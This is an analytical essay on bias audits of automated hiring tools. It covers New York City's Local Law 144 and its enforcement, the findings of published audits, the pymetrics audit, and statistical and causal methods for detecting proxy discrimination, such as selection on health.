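Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies in New York City from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. Enforcement began in July 2023.

A matching model easily meets the technical half of the definition, which covers software that makes predictions or classifications using inputs or weights that a computer at least partly chose. Under the other half, the law applies only if the employer uses the score as the sole factor, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight therefore seems to fall outside the law.

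The law also does not cover people who have not applied. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, confirms that employers need no audit for software that scans a bank of resumes or invites people to apply. A recruiter can therefore, without an audit, use a similarity search like LinkedIn's to find people resembling the current team.

For tools that select applicants or sort them into classes, the auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios. For tools that output a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The scoring rate can hide a large difference at the top of the ranking. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, but the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About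 45% of the women and 55% of the men score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it will interview about 7.8% of the women and 12.2% of the men, a ratio of 0.64.

The city's example of a scoring tool rates applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women, 0.58 for white applicants, and 0.33 for Asian women, though the example includes only twelve Asian women. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, because the law requires no particular action whatever the audit shows, as DCWP confirms. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles claims under the city's own discrimination law.

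The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. It doesn't have to cover disability, age or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research suggesting that industry lobbying contributed to this omission. The audit also doesn't have to cover temperament or family wealth, which is less surprising because US discrimination law doesn't generally protect them.

Employers must tell candidates in the notice which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess, but they can list only the criteria they know about. If a model has learned to reward a short commute or good health without anyone noticing, candidates won't learn about it from the notice.

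### How well the city enforces the law

The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

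Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe the set as 32 companies instead of 32 audits, but give the same figure of 17. They report that DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said that limited resources were why it relied mainly on complaints. Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance when most test complaints went astray. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. (Timko and Schmidt were writing for the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

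Even a perfect complaints system would do little about unintended criteria. People can file a complaint through DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, which lists three grounds: the employer did not get an audit, did not post a summary, or did not give notice. An employer can meet all three requirements and still use a tool that selects on health. The city may learn more from New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

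### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits that employers and vendors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of such companies use software to track applicants. The rest haven't necessarily broken the law, because much of this software may fall outside it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers theirs. But an employer with embarrassing results has some reason to decide that it doesn't, so the published results may be better than average.

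Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. One possible reason is that vendors have learned to remove differences between men and women. Another is that a comparison by race involves more groups, some of them tiny, so a ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance more often.

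In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could change the impact ratios by assuming, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belonged to it. In the city's example, the model selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84, but there are also 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the model rejected them, the ratio would fall to 0.51. If it selected all of them, the ratio would rise to 1.27. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. This assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones.

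The rule allows auditors to use invented "test data" where there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did. In some cases, auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will produce similar results for every group however the tool behaves. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling is a particular problem for matching models because, if a vendor trains a separate model on each client's staff, the average can hide one client's low ratio.

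Some auditors still gave verdicts. One stated whether each tool had "passed", even when data on sex or race was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### The pymetrics system

The best-documented audit of a matching model is much more thorough than these and predates the enforcement of Local Law 144. The audited company, pymetrics, was founded in 2013 and sells a screening service in which applicants play twelve short computer games adapted from psychology experiments. Wilson and colleagues describe the system and their audit of it.

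An analyst from pymetrics first asks the client what the job involves and how it measures performance. The client then has employees in that job play the games, and the developer uses three sets of players:

- The "in group" consists of the client's high-performing incumbents, typically 50 to 100 people.
- The "out group" is the comparison pool, a sample from pymetrics' database of more than two million players, chosen to approximate the people likely to apply.
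- The "bias group" is a separate set, typically of more than 10,000 players, who have stated their gender and ethnicity in an optional survey. It contains equal proportions of each group that the company tests.

In the code that the auditors examined, the games produced 64 features, or measurements of how a person plays. The developer trains a support vector machine to separate the in group from the out group. This type of classifier looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. An applicant's score depends on which side of the boundary they fall on and how far they are from it.

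The developer then runs the model on the bias group. The software typically recommends people who score above the 50th percentile and highly recommends those above the 70th, so the developer calculates impact ratios at both cut-offs. If any ratio for gender or ethnicity falls below 0.8, the model fails. The software searches for a combination of features that predicts well and passes. If it finds none, the analyst may go back to the client and choose the incumbents differently. The company says it never deploys a model that fails.

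This procedure directly addresses the kind of skew that appeared in the Facebook experiment. If a client's best salespeople were all men and served as the in group, a classifier would learn to prefer men. The search would then have to drop or replace features until women passed at a rate of at least 80% of the men's rate.

But the search detects only differences between the labelled groups. Suppose a feature based on reaction time lowers the scores of people who take a certain medicine, and equal shares of men and women, and of each ethnic group, take it. The feature has no effect on the impact ratios, so the developer has no reason to remove it based on the test. Removing other features could increase its weight. This follows from the test's design, but no one has observed it in a pymetrics model.

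### What the 2021 audit confirmed

A team from Northeastern University audited the software in summer 2020. They had the source code, seven completed client projects with the clients' names removed, and the full data from one of them. They published the paper in 2021 with four pymetrics employees as co-authors, but state that the company did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The company paid for the work through a grant to the university before seeing the findings.

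The auditors confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups. They also confirmed that the company used demographic data only to test models, not to train them.

They then tried to cheat the test by feeding the software manipulated in-groups. In every attempt, either the search found a model that passed or the software reported that the model had failed. A careless or dishonest employee could still have uploaded a model without testing it, because the production system did not repeat the test. The company's safeguard was a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed.

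The auditors focused most on missing data. The company fills gaps in a player's record with the median value, and the auditors found that some ethnic groups had significantly more gaps than others. The distributions of 30 of the 64 features also differed significantly between men and women under one statistical test, and 19 did under another. The model they examined still satisfied the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, with each of the several methods they used to fill the gaps. So the games contained information about gender, but men and women passed at similar enough rates to satisfy the rule.

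The audit's agreed scope was narrow, and *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) states its limits on the first page. The auditors did not question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or of the groups it tested. They did not examine combinations of race and gender, whether the games measure ability or predict performance at work, or the checks the company runs on models already in use. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* adds that the auditors published no bias statistics for finished models, but still rates the audit well above one of the vendor HireVue, in which the auditor read documents about a single assessment and did not analyse data or models.

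The audit did not compare groups by health. The games have built-in adjustments for players with colour-blindness or dyslexia, but the bias group had no disability labels, so it could not be used to check the effect of those adjustments. The audit therefore provides no evidence on whether pymetrics' models selected on health.

### How a model can select on health and pass

A made-up example shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. A firm receives 10,000 applications, half of them from women. Among applicants of each sex, 20% have a certain health condition, compared with 10% of the firm's current employees. The firm's matching model passes 16% of applicants with the condition and 36% of those without it.

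| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,000 | 1,600 | 32% | 1.00 |
| Men | 5,000 | 1,600 | 32% | 1.00 |
| With the condition | 2,000 | 320 | 16% | 0.44 |
| Without the condition | 8,000 | 2,880 | 36% | 1.00 |

An audit by sex gives a perfect result. The model selects 3,200 people, of whom 320 (10%) have the condition, the same share as in the workforce. A developer who wants the selected applicants to resemble the staff would see this as a success.

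The ratio of 0.44 does not depend on how many people the firm selects. Those selected include one person with the condition for every nine without it, while the applicants include one for every four without it. Dividing 1/9 by 1/4 gives 0.44. Any model that reproduces this workforce's mix from these applicants will have the same impact ratio by health. For the earlier warehouse, where 9 of 153 staff and 100 of 1,000 applicants were ill, the ratio is 0.56. A real model may select a lower or higher share of people with the condition than its workforce has, depending on how much the inputs reveal and how strictly it ranks.

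A model can pass the audit even if the condition is more common in one sex. If 24% of the women and 16% of the men have it, the selection rate is 31.2% for women and 32.8% for men. The impact ratio is then 0.95, well above 0.8.

The general formula shows why. Let p be the share of women with the condition and q the share of men. Assume that sex matters only through health, so that a woman and a man with the same health status have the same chance of passing. The women's selection rate is

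0.16p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 − 0.20p,

and the men's is 0.36 − 0.20q by the same reasoning. If the condition is more common in women, their impact ratio is

(0.36 − 0.20p) / (0.36 − 0.20q).

A group's selection rate would be 20 percentage points lower if everyone in it had the condition than if no one did, so a difference of eight points in prevalence lowers the rate by only 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 points. When q is 16%, the men's selection rate is 0.328, and the women's rate must fall below 0.8 × 0.328 = 0.2624 to breach the four-fifths rule. That happens only if p exceeds 48.8%, about three times the prevalence among men.

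Making the model harsher doesn't change the picture much. If r is the impact ratio for people with the condition, the formula becomes

[1 − (1 − r)p] / [1 − (1 − r)q].

If a model rejected every applicant with the condition, r would be 0 and the ratio would be (1 − p)/(1 − q). With 24% of women and 16% of men affected, that is 0.90. Pregnancy is a more extreme case because q is zero. If 5% of female applicants were pregnant and a model rejected all of them but treated everyone else alike, the impact ratio by sex would be 0.95. The model would breach the four-fifths rule only if more than a fifth of female applicants were pregnant.

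A standard audit by sex or race can catch an unintended criterion based on a trait that is heavily concentrated in one group. If 60% of women and 5% of men had the condition in the original example, the ratio would be 0.69 and the auditor would see a breach. The audit is poor at detecting a trait spread across all the groups it compares.

### Whether auditing more attributes would solve this

The obvious remedy for an audit that misses health is to compare applicants by health. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require tests for more groups, and mention disability, pregnancy and age. According to the pymetrics documents that Wilson and colleagues quote, clients can already request tests on additional demographic groups. In the example above, comparing applicants by health would reveal the ratio of 0.44.

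It would also help at real firms that have the records, but many do not. Most of the large employers that Rieke and colleagues examined did not invite applicants to disclose a disability, and applicants who are invited may fear that answering will count against them. Under the New York rule, auditors cannot estimate the missing data, because DCWP bars inferred demographic data from these audits.

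An audit can still detect a disparity when only some people disclose their condition, provided they are typical of those who don't. Suppose only 500 of the 2,000 people with the condition disclose it, and they are typical of the rest. The auditor would count the other 1,500 as healthy, which lowers the apparent selection rate of healthy applicants from 36% to 32.8%. The impact ratio would be 0.49 instead of 0.44, still an obvious breach. But the audit could miss the disparity if those who disclose are not typical. People with mild conditions may be more willing to mention them, and the model may treat these people like anyone else.

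Even with better disclosure, an audit that uses broad categories can miss a model's rejection of everyone with a particular condition. Suppose 2,000 applicants report a disability, and 200 of them have a hand tremor that affects how they play a game. The model rejects all 200 and passes 36% of everyone else. It then selects 648 of the 2,000 disabled applicants, or 32.4%, and the impact ratio for disability is 0.90. The combined result for disability obscures the effect of the tremor, just as the results by sex obscured the effect of the health condition. The auditor could split disability into specific conditions, but the groups would soon become very small.

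Small groups produce false alarms. If an attribute splits 200 applicants into two groups of 100, and the model passes people in both at a true rate of 32%, chance alone will push the observed impact ratio below 0.8 more than a quarter of the time. An auditor who checked 20 such attributes could expect five or six apparent breaches from a model that used none of them. The problem is worse for combinations of attributes, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and even 10,000 applicants would leave fewer than ten people in each on average.

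An impact ratio can also miss a criterion that the auditor has recorded. If a model penalises both extremes of caution, as in the earlier example, an auditor who splits applicants into a more cautious and a less cautious half will find an impact ratio of 1.0.

Vendors may also resist a longer list. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of race and gender. But choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators don't recognise could create grounds for a legal dispute, so the parties left combinations out of the audit.

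An audit can only check attributes that someone has thought to list. Age, disability and pregnancy are easy to list because laws already name them. But a model trained on 50 people who happen to be early risers, or who all learned the same spreadsheet program, may score applicants higher when their data contain traces of those habits. The applicants it scores lower may not belong to any group that a personnel database would record.

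## Testing for a recorded trait by causal proxy analysis

Suppose an auditor has listed chronic fatigue as a suspect trait, and 2,000 applicants have agreed to fill in a confidential questionnaire that measures it. The auditor can start by comparing their answers with the model's scores. If tired applicants score lower, the model is skewed against them, but the comparison doesn't show why. The scores may depend on something that reveals fatigue, such as slow responses in a game, or on a skill that tired applicants happen to lack. Proxy analysis is meant to distinguish these explanations by examining the model's calculations and the causes of its inputs.

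### Proxy capacity and proxy use

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes proxy capacity, which depends on the applicants and their data, from proxy use, which also depends on the model. For example, postcode may be a potential proxy for race because of where people live, but whether a lender's model uses it as one also depends on the model.

Capacity is weak evidence by itself. Almost any two interesting variables correlate a little, so an auditor who goes what Tschantz calls "proxy fishing" could flag most of a model's inputs as proxies. Capacity also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. An auditor should therefore measure capacity among applicants for the job in question.

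Averages can hide capacity in a small part of the data. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants have a disability, and 50 of those 2,000 use a screen reader that leaves their cursor data blank. The correlation between a blank and disability is only 0.14, but everyone with a blank is disabled. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such pockets. The auditor divides an input's values into regions, finds the region where the trait is most common, and flags the input if the trait's share there reaches a threshold. If π is the trait's share among all applicants, the threshold is

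Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

The auditor chooses B, the number of times more likely people with the trait must be to fall in the region than people without it. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a trait that half of applicants have and 37% for one that 3% have. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a B of about 614 for the rarer trait, so it would seldom flag a proxy for a rare illness. Sharma works for the lender Upstart and designed the test for lending, but the formula is not specific to loans.

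Proxy use also has more than one definition. An auditor can change the proxy while holding every other input fixed and see whether the score changes, or change the proxy and let everything that depends on it change too. Suppose a model ignores gaps in employment but rewards years of experience. Changing only the gap has no effect on the score, but a person who spends a year out of work has one year less experience and scores lower.

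### A trait that no single input reveals

Checking inputs one at a time can fail when two of them reveal a trait only in combination. Suppose applicants play a game that produces a speed score, x₁, and an accuracy score, x₂. Let T be freedom from fatigue and U be haste. Rested players are both faster and more accurate, while hasty players gain speed and lose accuracy:

x₁ = T/2 + U

x₂ = T/2 − U

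T and U are independent and each have variance 1. The variance of x₁ is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 and its covariance with T is 1/2, so its correlation with T is 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45. The same is true of x₂. Squaring this correlation gives 0.2, so either input alone accounts for 20% of the variation in fatigue. But x₁ + x₂ equals T exactly, because haste cancels out.

Now suppose the model's score is

s = x₁ + x₂ + 2K = T + 2K,

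where K is an independent skill with a variance of 1. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 = 5, and fatigue supplies 1/5 of it, or 20%. An auditor who looked at the inputs separately would see two mediocre proxies. Each has a variance equal to 25% of the score's, and 20% of that variance relates to fatigue. Multiplying these figures and adding the results for the two inputs gives 10%, half the true contribution.

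This auditor would miss the trait altogether with a correlation cut-off of 0.5, but would flag both inputs with a cut-off of 0.2. A stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem, though. If haste affects the inputs five times as much, so that x₁ = T/2 + 5U and x₂ = T/2 − 5U, each input's correlation with fatigue falls to 0.10, below both cut-offs. The inputs still sum to T, and the score is the same as before.

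The auditor could instead predict fatigue from all the inputs together. This works perfectly here, but it shows only that the inputs contain enough information to predict fatigue, not that the model uses that information. If the original model's score were x₁ − x₂ + 2K, for example, it would equal 2U + 2K and would not depend on fatigue, yet the inputs would predict fatigue just as well.

### Searching a program for proxies

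The solution of Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, is to look for proxies among the model's intermediate calculations. They treat the model as a program and search for a calculation that both matches the trait closely and affects the output. The search has four steps:

1. Split the program into a part that calculates an intermediate result, X, and the rest, which uses that result. In a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no tests, X could be the answer to "Was this person out of work for more than six months?"
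2. Measure the association between X and the trait, Z. The formula is 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other.
3. Measure influence. Draw two applicants at random, give the first one the second one's value of X, and leave the rest of the first one's data alone. Influence is the probability that this changes the model's decision.
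4. Repeat for every part of the program, and report each one whose association is at least ε and whose influence is at least δ. The auditor chooses both thresholds.

A person or body then judges whether each reported proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues call this judge a "normative judgment oracle," and their method does not specify how it decides.

Association and influence can both be small even when a model passes people with the trait at a much lower rate than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are ill, and 60 of them and 90 of the other 900 have a long employment gap on their records. Half of applicants pass a skills test, regardless of health or work history, and the model passes those who also have no long gap. The gap's association with illness is 0.09 and its influence is 0.13, yet the model passes 20% of ill applicants and 45% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.44.

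The figure is low partly because the association has to run in both directions. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate changing rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals its user's sex, but sex doesn't reveal the locker number, so the number is a poor proxy by this measure. Calculating from the number whether the locker is in the women's room gives a perfect proxy. Requiring association in both directions helps the search isolate the part of an input that matters. It also avoids flagging nearly every model, since, as Datta and colleagues point out, a large enough set of inputs will usually predict any protected attribute.

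The search can find proxies that a comparison of selection rates would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses postcodes to identify white customers, and disguises this by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to want one. The offers show no association with race, but the program still contains a calculation that predicts race and changes decisions.

Datta and colleagues tried the method on three sets of real data. The largest was a census dataset of about 48,000 people, which they used to build a decision tree that predicts high income, as a bank might do for loans. They had removed gender from the data, but the tree's first test was about relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife". They also used records of 118 candidates to examine the rule for promoting firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, which led to the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*.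 The association with race was 0.051 and 0.060 for the rule's two branches, which covered promotions to lieutenant and captain, but it was diluted to 0.044 for the rule as a whole.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same team, shows why an auditor should repeat the search after any repair. The researchers trained an income model on the same census data and looked for proxies for marital status. When they deleted relationship status and retrained the model, it had a new proxy that combined age, sex and capital losses. Their repair method instead replaces the proxy calculation with a constant and leaves most of the model unchanged.

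Some of the companion paper's tests are closer to an audit for health. In a model that predicted which students would get poor grades, little time spent studying was a proxy for alcohol use. The researchers judged this acceptable because study time is plainly relevant to grades. With health as the sensitive trait, models for targeting credit-card advertisements contained a condition about the number of children in a family, which the researchers found concerning, and one about income, which they thought justifiable. They also planted a proxy for alcohol use at random places in a model, and the search found it every time. This is reassuring about the software, but the search was bound to find a proxy that formed a single sub-expression, because it examines every sub-expression.

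In the two-input example, the search would find x₁ + x₂ even if the code added the skill term in between, because the software accounts for the fact that the order of addition doesn't matter. Real linear models are harder to search because the number of possible sums doubles with each input. A model with 64 inputs, the number of features in the pymetrics software, has about 18 quintillion possible sums. The search can also miss a trait when many separate calculations are each only weakly associated with it. Neural networks are too large to search this way, though auditors can sometimes probe their internal representations instead.

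### Searching a linear model

For linear models, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, replace this enumeration with an optimisation problem. A linear model's score is a weighted sum,

s = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ.

They define a component as

P = α₁β₁x₁ + … + αₙβₙxₙ,

where every α lies between 0 and 1. A component can therefore contain all, some or none of each term. Its association with a trait T is the squared correlation, Cov(P,T)² / [Var(P) × Var(T)], and its influence is Var(P) / Var(s).

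In the two-input example, the component x₁ + x₂ has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.2, while the whole score has an association of 0.2 and an influence of 1. If a component includes both game scores and a fraction a of the skill term, its association is 1/(1 + 4a²) and its influence is (1 + 4a²)/5. The choice of component therefore determines whether the same dependence on fatigue appears as a perfect proxy with modest influence or a weak proxy with complete influence.

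The auditor sets a minimum association with the trait, ε, and searches for the most influential component that meets it. Yeom and colleagues explain this search geometrically, representing each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between their variables. Components that meet the minimum lie inside a cone around the trait's arrow, or around its opposite if the correlation is negative. The auditor looks for the longest component in either cone.

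Finding the longest arrow exactly is difficult because a standard algorithm can settle on one that is longest only in its neighbourhood. Yeom and colleagues therefore also solve an easier, convex problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one. They replace a component's length with the sum of the lengths of its terms, which is never smaller. If this upper bound is below the influence threshold in both cones, the model contains no proxy at the chosen thresholds. Otherwise, it may or may not contain one. For x₁ + x₂, the bound gives an influence of 1.0, five times the true figure, because it doesn't account for the cancellation of haste.

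They tested the method on two datasets about crime, and each search took less than a second. For one dataset, which covered 1,994 American communities, they trained a model to predict violent crime from 90 inputs after removing direct measures of race. The best single input had an association of 0.73 with racial make-up. One component combining 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. The problem in the two-input example therefore also arises in real data, although the gain from combining inputs was smaller.

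The other dataset came from the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The researchers didn't have the police model, so they built a linear one that reproduced about 80% of the variation in its scores. They tested it on data for 290,085 people. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.02, the most influential had an influence of 0.23. When the threshold was raised to 0.05, the highest influence was below 0.01. The search can therefore find little evidence of a proxy for race, though here it tested only an approximation of the police model.

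The method also reports proxies whose effects cancel out. In the model that scores applicants by x₁ − x₂ + 2K, the final score is independent of fatigue, but the component x₁ alone has an association of 0.2 and an influence of 1.25/8, or about 0.16. Yeom and colleagues defend this strictness by describing a police model that gives one race unfairly high risk scores. Someone could "repair" it by arbitrarily lowering some of those scores until the racial averages match, which would leave everyone else of that race no better off. The argument is good when a correction works only on average, but it is weak here because subtracting x₂ removes fatigue from every applicant's score.

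### Exempting a justified input

An input can predict a trait and still be a fair basis for selection. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one such input. They excuse a proxy component if it meets both of these conditions:

- The component is no longer a proxy when the exempt input is taken out.
- The component's association with the trait exceeds that of the exempt input by less than a small tolerance, ε′.

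Without the second condition, the auditor could miss a combination that reveals the trait because one of its inputs is justified. In the version of the example where haste matters five times as much, the employer might be able to justify selecting for accuracy. Removing accuracy from x₁ + x₂ leaves only speed, whose association with fatigue is 0.01, below a proxy threshold of 0.05. But x₁ + x₂ has an association of 1 with fatigue, while accuracy alone has an association of 0.01, so the auditor still reports the combination.

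In the Chicago data, no component had an association with race of 0.033 or more once gang membership was exempted. Much of the model's proxy use therefore came from that one input, and people could argue about whether using it was justified. Exempting a single input made little difference in the communities data because many others carried similar information.

Yeom and colleagues suggest that an exemption may be appropriate if the input directly affects the outcome that the model predicts. That reasoning is risky for matching models, whose target variable may be whether someone is an incumbent. Good health helps people remain incumbents, so an employer could use the suggestion to exempt health even when it is the criterion the auditor is investigating. The auditor should instead ask for evidence that the input affects job performance.

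### Intervening on a proxy

The methods so far use correlations to measure capacity, so they cannot establish whether illness causes an employment gap or just accompanies one. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. They define a proxy as a variable that the protected attribute influences and that the auditor thinks should not affect the score. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the auditor accepts.

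An intervention, written do(P = p), sets the proxy P to the value p for everyone, regardless of what would normally determine it, and lets the consequences follow. This differs from selecting people who already have that value. People with a two-year employment gap may differ from others in age, health and family circumstances, whereas do(gap = 2) imagines giving the same people a two-year gap. A model has no proxy discrimination, in this definition, if

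P(s | do(P = p)) = P(s | do(P = p′))

for every pair of values p and p′. In words, the distribution of scores must stay the same whatever value the intervention gives the proxy.

Kilbertus and colleagues show how to meet this condition in a linear model. Let A be illness, P the length of an employment gap in years, and X years of experience:

P = α_P A + N_P

X = α_X A + βP + N_X

s = λ_P P + λ_X X

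N_P and N_X stand for all other causes. The auditor first sets P to p, then substitutes the equation for X into the score:

s = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X A + N_X).

The bracketed coefficient of p is the gap's total effect on the score. The developer sets it to zero by requiring λ_P = −λ_X β, then retrains the model under that constraint.

Suppose each year out of work reduces experience by one year, so β = −1. The model adds 3 points per year of experience and subtracts 2 per year of gap. A one-year gap then lowers an applicant's score by 2 + 3 = 5 points. An auditor who altered only the gap would find a loss of 2 points, and a developer who deleted the gap from the inputs would still leave a loss of 3. To remove the whole effect, the model has to add 3 points for each year of gap, the same as it adds for a year of experience.

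Illness can still lower the score through α_X, for example by leading people to accept jobs that provide less relevant experience. The definition permits this because it forbids only the influence of the proxy. β must also be a causal effect. If the auditor estimates it by comparing people with and without gaps, the estimate will include some of the direct effect of illness on experience. The paper provides a definition and a derivation but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works on a real hiring model.

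### How the causal graph changes the answer

The same data can support different conclusions about a model, depending on how the data arose. Suppose a warehouse model gives points for speed in a lifting test, and ill applicants score 10 points lower on average because they lift more slowly. The table gives three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Would curing the illness raise the score? | How the causal approach treats lifting speed |
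|---|---|---|
| Illness slows people down, but forklifts do all the lifting in the job | Yes | As a proxy for illness |
| Older age makes people both slower and more often ill, and illness itself has no effect on speed | No | Not as a proxy for illness, though possibly as one for age |
| Illness slows people down, and the job consists of lifting by hand | Yes | As a resolving variable |

The methods of Datta and Yeom would produce the same association and influence in all three cases, because they don't use the causal explanation. An auditor could exempt lifting speed in the third case, but would need to know about the job.

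Researchers disagree about whether a criterion counts as a proxy for a trait when a common cause produces both. Tschantz thinks that requiring the trait to cause the proxy conflicts with how many people understand proxies. His example is an employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so selects people who are willing to gather shopping carts, a criterion he attributes to Walmart. Good health produces both the willingness and the low costs, so the criterion serves the employer's purpose even though neither causes the other. For an audit of unintended criteria, Tschantz's broader view seems the safer starting point, because ill applicants lose points regardless of the causal structure. That structure matters more for choosing a remedy.

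The choice of graph also affects ordinary comparisons between groups. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give an invented example in which an employer hires 5 of 12 women and 5 of 12 men. For jobs with flexible schedules, it hires 2 of 8 women and 1 of 4 men, the same rate. For the other jobs, it hires 3 of 4 women and 4 of 8 men. Had equal numbers of each sex applied for each type of job, the rates would have been 50% for women and 37.5% for men. This adjustment is reasonable if applicants chose freely between the jobs, but it would hide the harm if the employer had steered women towards the flexible jobs, which are harder to get.

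A trait often affects the score by several routes at once, some of them justified. If ill applicants lose 10 points, 6 might come from a lifting test that reflects the job and 4 from employment gaps. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) estimate such a split in *PopResume* for language models that score resumes. They generated 60,800 resumes for five occupations from American population statistics, so that sex, race, education, experience, names and addresses occurred in realistic combinations. They then divided the effect of a protected attribute into one part that passes through education and experience and another that passes through name and address. Across eight models, they found five patterns of discrimination that overall comparisons missed.

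This approach needs only the models' scores, so it is practical for commercial language models whose internal calculations an auditor cannot see. But the researchers had to decide which routes were legitimate, and they acknowledge that the routes could be divided differently. An auditor testing for health this way would need data on how illness, qualifications and proxies occur together among applicants, which may be hard to obtain.

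More applicant data will not necessarily reveal the right graph. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two graphs that produce the same data, even though the attribute affects the score only through a resolving variable in the first graph and by other routes in the second. They prove that, in general, no test based only on the joint distribution of the data can distinguish such cases. The auditor needs an experiment or outside evidence, such as medical knowledge of how an illness affects lifting speed.

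### What the auditor has to supply

All these procedures also need a named trait. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) represents background knowledge as logical rules that relate people's attributes, and proves that no input counts as a proxy if the rules don't mention the protected attribute. The statistical methods have the same requirement, because nobody can calculate an association with a column that isn't in the data.

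Random error in the measure of the trait lowers the measured associations. If half the variation in the fatigue questionnaire is random error, every squared correlation with fatigue halves. The perfect proxy x₁ + x₂ would then have an association of 0.5, and each game score alone would have 0.1. An auditor who finds a weak association should check how reliable the questionnaire is before clearing the model.

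Searching through many combinations creates the opposite risk of finding proxies that exist only by chance. If an auditor predicts a trait from 64 irrelevant inputs in a sample of 200 applicants, a linear regression will on average appear to explain 32% of the trait's variation. The auditor can avoid this error by searching for proxies in one part of the sample and measuring their association with the trait in another.

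The auditor also has to choose the thresholds. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either of their two thresholds much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. Thresholds don't transfer between methods. The employment gap has an association of 0.09 on Datta's measure but 0.18 on Yeom's. Even within one method, a small change can reverse the result. For example, a threshold of 0.05 would flag both branches of the firefighters' promotion rule but not the rule as a whole. Tschantz finds no firm cut-off for any of these measures. An auditor should therefore choose the thresholds before seeing the results, and report the measured values alongside the thresholds.

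Finally, influence on the score doesn't prove that anyone intended it. A developer who trained a model on well-rested incumbents could get positive weights on speed and accuracy without thinking about fatigue. The association and influence would be identical if an employer had chosen the same weights deliberately to exclude tired people.

An auditor with access to the training process can investigate why the model uses a proxy by retraining it with the trait as an extra input. If the weights on speed and accuracy then fall, the model was probably using those inputs as a substitute for fatigue. Tschantz warns that the test can mislead when two inputs are equally useful, because some training methods split the weight between them, making each look like a proxy for the other. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz make the reason a proxy is useful central to their definition of proxy discrimination.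 But a fall in the weights explains only the training algorithm's behaviour, and an employer with no interest in fatigue could get the same result.

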